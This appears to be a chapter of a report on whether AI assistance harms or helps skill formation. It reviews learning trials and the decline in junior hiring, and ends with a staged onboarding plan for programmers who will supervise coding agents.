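Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls the wider version of this problem the stock–formation gap. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with people applying skills they already have (the "stock"). These records don't show whether anyone is forming new skills, because that requires testing the same person without the AI. Controlled trials do this, but with around a thousand people at most. Fan argues that current records couldn't show it if AI were eroding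 skills across the population, but does not claim that it is.

Several of the trials Fan gathers show the gap between assisted work and later ability. The best known, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), studied about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but their grades on a later exam without AI were 17% lower. Liu and colleagues also found better results with AI and worse results after it was gone, in trials with 1,222 participants in total. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

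Fan explains these results with a distinction that learning researchers draw between performance, which is how well someone does during practice, and learning, which is what remains after a delay and in new conditions. Recalling a fact, checking an answer and correcting a mistake make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer. If an AI does these parts of the task, practice goes more smoothly, but the person may learn less.

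Trainees are not good judges of their own learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students in the mathematics trial who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how well they were learning. Asking new programmers whether they feel ready to supervise an agent is therefore a weak test of their readiness.

Practice records can also be misleading. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less, by about 18 rating points. He found no clear association among users who had reached the elite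 contests. Among recent entrants who reached the finals of one of these contests, those who shifted more towards the AI-like pattern tended to score higher.

Yao interprets his results to mean that some people replace their practice with AI while others use AI to practise better, and that only a test without AI can tell them apart. He could not observe AI use directly, and someone may solve a problem at the first attempt through skill rather than AI. Regardless of his data, if the same record could come from a strong programmer or a strong tool, the team needs another way to find out which it was.

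### When AI helps people learn

Some trials have found the opposite effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the comparison group, or 0.28 standard deviations of that group's scores. A week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead.

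Most of these students used AI to explain the topic, and as a group they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The few who had AI do the work submitted better essays at first, but this advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without AI. As in the Trio experiment, students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A student can learn how carbon capture works from a good explanation, but learning to debug requires debugging, and an AI that supplies working code removes the need for it. Study time may also explain part of the difference, since the two groups of undergraduates studied for about the same time, whereas Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users stopped sooner. It can't explain all of it, because the two groups in the Trio experiment also took about the same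 time and the AI group still learned less.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool and tested them a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more, although outside forecasters had predicted the opposite. The researchers think AI can help by supplying good examples that fit what the learner is doing. Examples alone probably teach less about debugging, because working code doesn't show the mistakes its author avoided, whereas most of what makes a cover letter good is visible on the page.

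Averages can hide both effects. Yao describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with or without AI. On a later task without AI, junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did well or badly. If a team trains two newcomers the same way, one may therefore learn quickly and the other very little, and their work with AI may look the same.

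### Comparing ways to train

Contractor and Reyes compare six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI tool and steered some learners towards using it to support their own work. In four of the six, the steered learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, Franco and colleagues found that written advice reduced how often learners pasted questions into the tool but did not raise their exam scores, so telling trainees to use AI responsibly may not be enough.

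#### Attempting first and asking later

A trainee who tries a problem before asking for help has to choose an approach and find out where it fails. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from 124 adults solving logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could give up a few points to have the AI reveal the position of one object.

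People who spent more of their time working alone before asking AI for help improved more by the final part, when nobody had AI. Once the researchers accounted for time spent working alone, how often people asked made no difference. But participants chose when to ask, and persistent people may learn faster anyway. The researchers did randomly vary the price of help, and people with cheap help improved less than people with none, though the evidence for this was weak.

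Trainees can also struggle for too long. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan cites, students who received only reflective questions often failed to act on them. They revised less than students who received direct advice, and students who received both revised most. Bergh and Vassar's team stepped in when a student had made no progress for ten minutes, offering ideas but no code. A workplace could use a similar rule with a longer limit, since real faults take longer to find than those in a short exercise.

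#### Explanations and hints without code

In the mathematics trial, a third group of students used the same GPT-4 model, set up to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Their practice grades were 127% higher than those of students who practised without AI, and their exam grades without it were not detectably lower. The hints removed the detectable harm but didn't raise exam grades above those of students who practised without AI, so high practice grades were again a poor measure of what students had learned.

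The closest comparison in programming is the seven people in the Trio experiment who asked only about concepts. They scored 65%, about the same as people without AI, and finished in 22 minutes. If later trials confirm this, a trainee could save a little time without learning less. The team should use the tool's settings to limit trainees to conceptual questions where it can, since a tired trainee with a deadline will be tempted to ask for the answer. Shen and Tamkin mention the learning modes in ChatGPT and Claude Code but did not test them.

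An AI can also comment on the trainee's attempt. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, also cited by Fan, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The same method is easy to apply to debugging, though debugging is a very different skill. The trainee writes down what they think is wrong with the program and why, and the AI points out what the explanation doesn't account for.

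#### Removing help in stages

Trainers often begin with a fully worked example, then give hints, and finally give no help. This makes sense because beginners can't do much with a problem they don't understand, and someone who always gets hints hasn't shown that they can work alone. Contractor and Reyes do not describe any of their six experiments as gradually removing help, so the case for doing this in AI-assisted training rests mostly on reasoning.

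Two related results are encouraging. AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder Not Easier* reports a trial in which an AI system matched each student's next practice problem to their current ability. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without AI than students who worked through a fixed sequence. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a fractions trial that used an easily copied rule. Some students who made a mistake had to answer three questions on the same skill correctly in a row. Students who had both this rule and an AI tutor made a small gain, scoring about three percentage points higher a week later than students with conventional instruction.

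#### Practising on seeded faults

Seeded faults are defects planted for practice. Bainbridge argued that nobody can train operators to respond correctly to a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. One is to compare a case that works with one that fails, as in the earlier example of the missing Portuguese sales.

Teaching the strategy only in general terms doesn't seem to work well. In an eight-week experiment, Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025), in *Context-Specific Instruction*, had 44 students look for seeded faults in programs of about 160 to 4,000 lines. Some students got no instructions, some got abstract guidelines, some got concrete steps that could apply to any program, and some got steps written for the particular code. After one session, the students with code-specific steps found 80% of the faults, while the other groups found between 20% and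 44%. The code-specific group still found 80% after a three-week break. They took around 14 minutes per fault, while the other groups eventually took between 22 and 27.

Each group had only about 11 students, who knew that every program contained exactly one faulty statement and only had to locate it. In real programs, a symptom may have two causes, or a cause outside the code. Instructions written for particular code might also be less helpful with the next program.

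The result is consistent with Bainbridge. Trainees need a strategy that works on unfamiliar faults, but they probably learn it best by seeing it applied to real code. A trainer could demonstrate the comparison on a refund email that some customers never received, then have the trainee try it on delivery charges, and later on a stock report. The last test should use a part of the system the trainee hasn't practised on, because otherwise they may pass by remembering where faults tend to be.

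### Junior hiring and the supply of supervisors

None of these methods helps if companies stop hiring junior programmers. Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as early evidence that junior hiring has fallen at firms adopting AI. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

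This evidence is worrying for programming, but it covers many occupations and can't show how many programmers will be able to supervise agents in ten years. Companies may also have cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as earlier overhiring. If agents keep improving, the industry may need fewer supervisors.

The delay makes the problem hard to manage. Suppose a company has 40 experienced supervisors and loses a tenth of them each year. A new programmer takes five years to become a supervisor, and half of those hired leave before then, so the company has to hire eight juniors a year to replace the four supervisors it loses. If it cuts hiring to four a year, it saves money at once, and the number of supervisors stays the same for five years because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. After that it gains only two supervisors a year, which leaves it with 38 in the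 sixth year and about 32 in the tenth. If it notices the shortfall in the sixth year and doubles its hiring again, the extra recruits won't be ready until the eleventh.

The company could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but only if other companies have kept training them. Each company has a reason to leave the expense of training to its competitors.

Companies need to hire juniors who can later replace supervisors, but hiring them doesn't guarantee that they will learn the necessary skills. If a company hires eight juniors a year and has them approve agents' work from the first day, they may have the right job title but much less of the skill, and the company's hiring figures would not reveal the problem.

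### An onboarding plan

The following plan is for a programmer who has nearly always worked with AI and is new to a team that runs an online shop. The team gives the agent more freedom as the newcomer shows that they can do the underlying work. The stages follow from the evidence above, but the times and pass marks are judgements, and no trial has tested the plan as a whole.

| Stage | What the trainee does | Pass mark |
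|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4: learn the code | Makes small changes by hand. AI can explain the code but not write it. | Changes the program without AI, correctly predicts the result for at least four of five test orders, and explains any miss. |
| Weeks 5–10: find faults | Works on seeded faults, first with a worked example, then with hints, then alone. | Finds and explains at least five of six new faults without AI. |
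| Weeks 11–16: supervise | Gives an agent tasks that are easy to undo, and reviews the results. | Identifies at least eight of ten planted defects, with no more than two false alarms. |
| Weeks 17–24: take over | Joins outage drills and goes on call beside an experienced programmer. | In three different drills, limits the damage first and then finds the cause without AI. |
| Three months later: check again | Does ordinary work with an agent. | Finds and explains at least five of six more new faults without AI. |

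In the second stage, the trainee spends at least 20 minutes on a fault before asking for a hint, and writes down one theory and the evidence for it. A trainee who misses a fault must solve three more of the same general kind in a row before moving on, a rule borrowed from the fractions trial. The final check is included because most of the experiments on programmers tested people within two days, and a trainee may do well at the end of a course but later forget much of it.

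Before using a set of faults as a test, the team should give it to two experienced programmers. If they can't find five of the six, the faults are too hard or the description of the symptoms is too vague.

With only six faults, the result still depends partly on luck. A trainee who can find half of all such faults has about an 11% chance of getting five or six right. One who can find 90% has an 89% chance, so about one capable trainee in nine will fail. The team should therefore respond to a failure with another two weeks of practice and a second test with different faults. A second attempt raises the capable trainee's chance of passing to almost 99%, but it also raises the weaker trainee's chance to 21%, even if they have learned nothing in between. The later stages give the team more chances to notice a weak trainee who has passed.

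Someone has to supervise the tests. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), unsupervised students spent steadily less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve once ChatGPT was released, but supervised students did not. A trainee who takes the test at home and thinks their job depends on it has a stronger reason to cheat than most of these people had.

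The team needs individual scores for trainees, unlike when it tests whether its reviewers as a group are still catching defects. It uses a pass mark to decide how much responsibility each trainee gets. The trainee and their mentor should see the results, but the manager needs to know only which stage the trainee has reached. Ranking trainees by their scores would be as unreliable as ranking reviewers.

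If training takes eight hours of the trainee's week and three of the mentor's, the first 24 weeks take 264 hours, or between six and seven weeks of one person's work. The trainee does useful tasks the rest of the time, though more slowly at first than with an unrestricted agent. A team that can't spare this much time for every newcomer could shorten the first stage for people who pass its test on the first day. It should be more reluctant to shorten the second stage, because the programmers in the Trio experiment who used AI fell furthest behind in finding faults.
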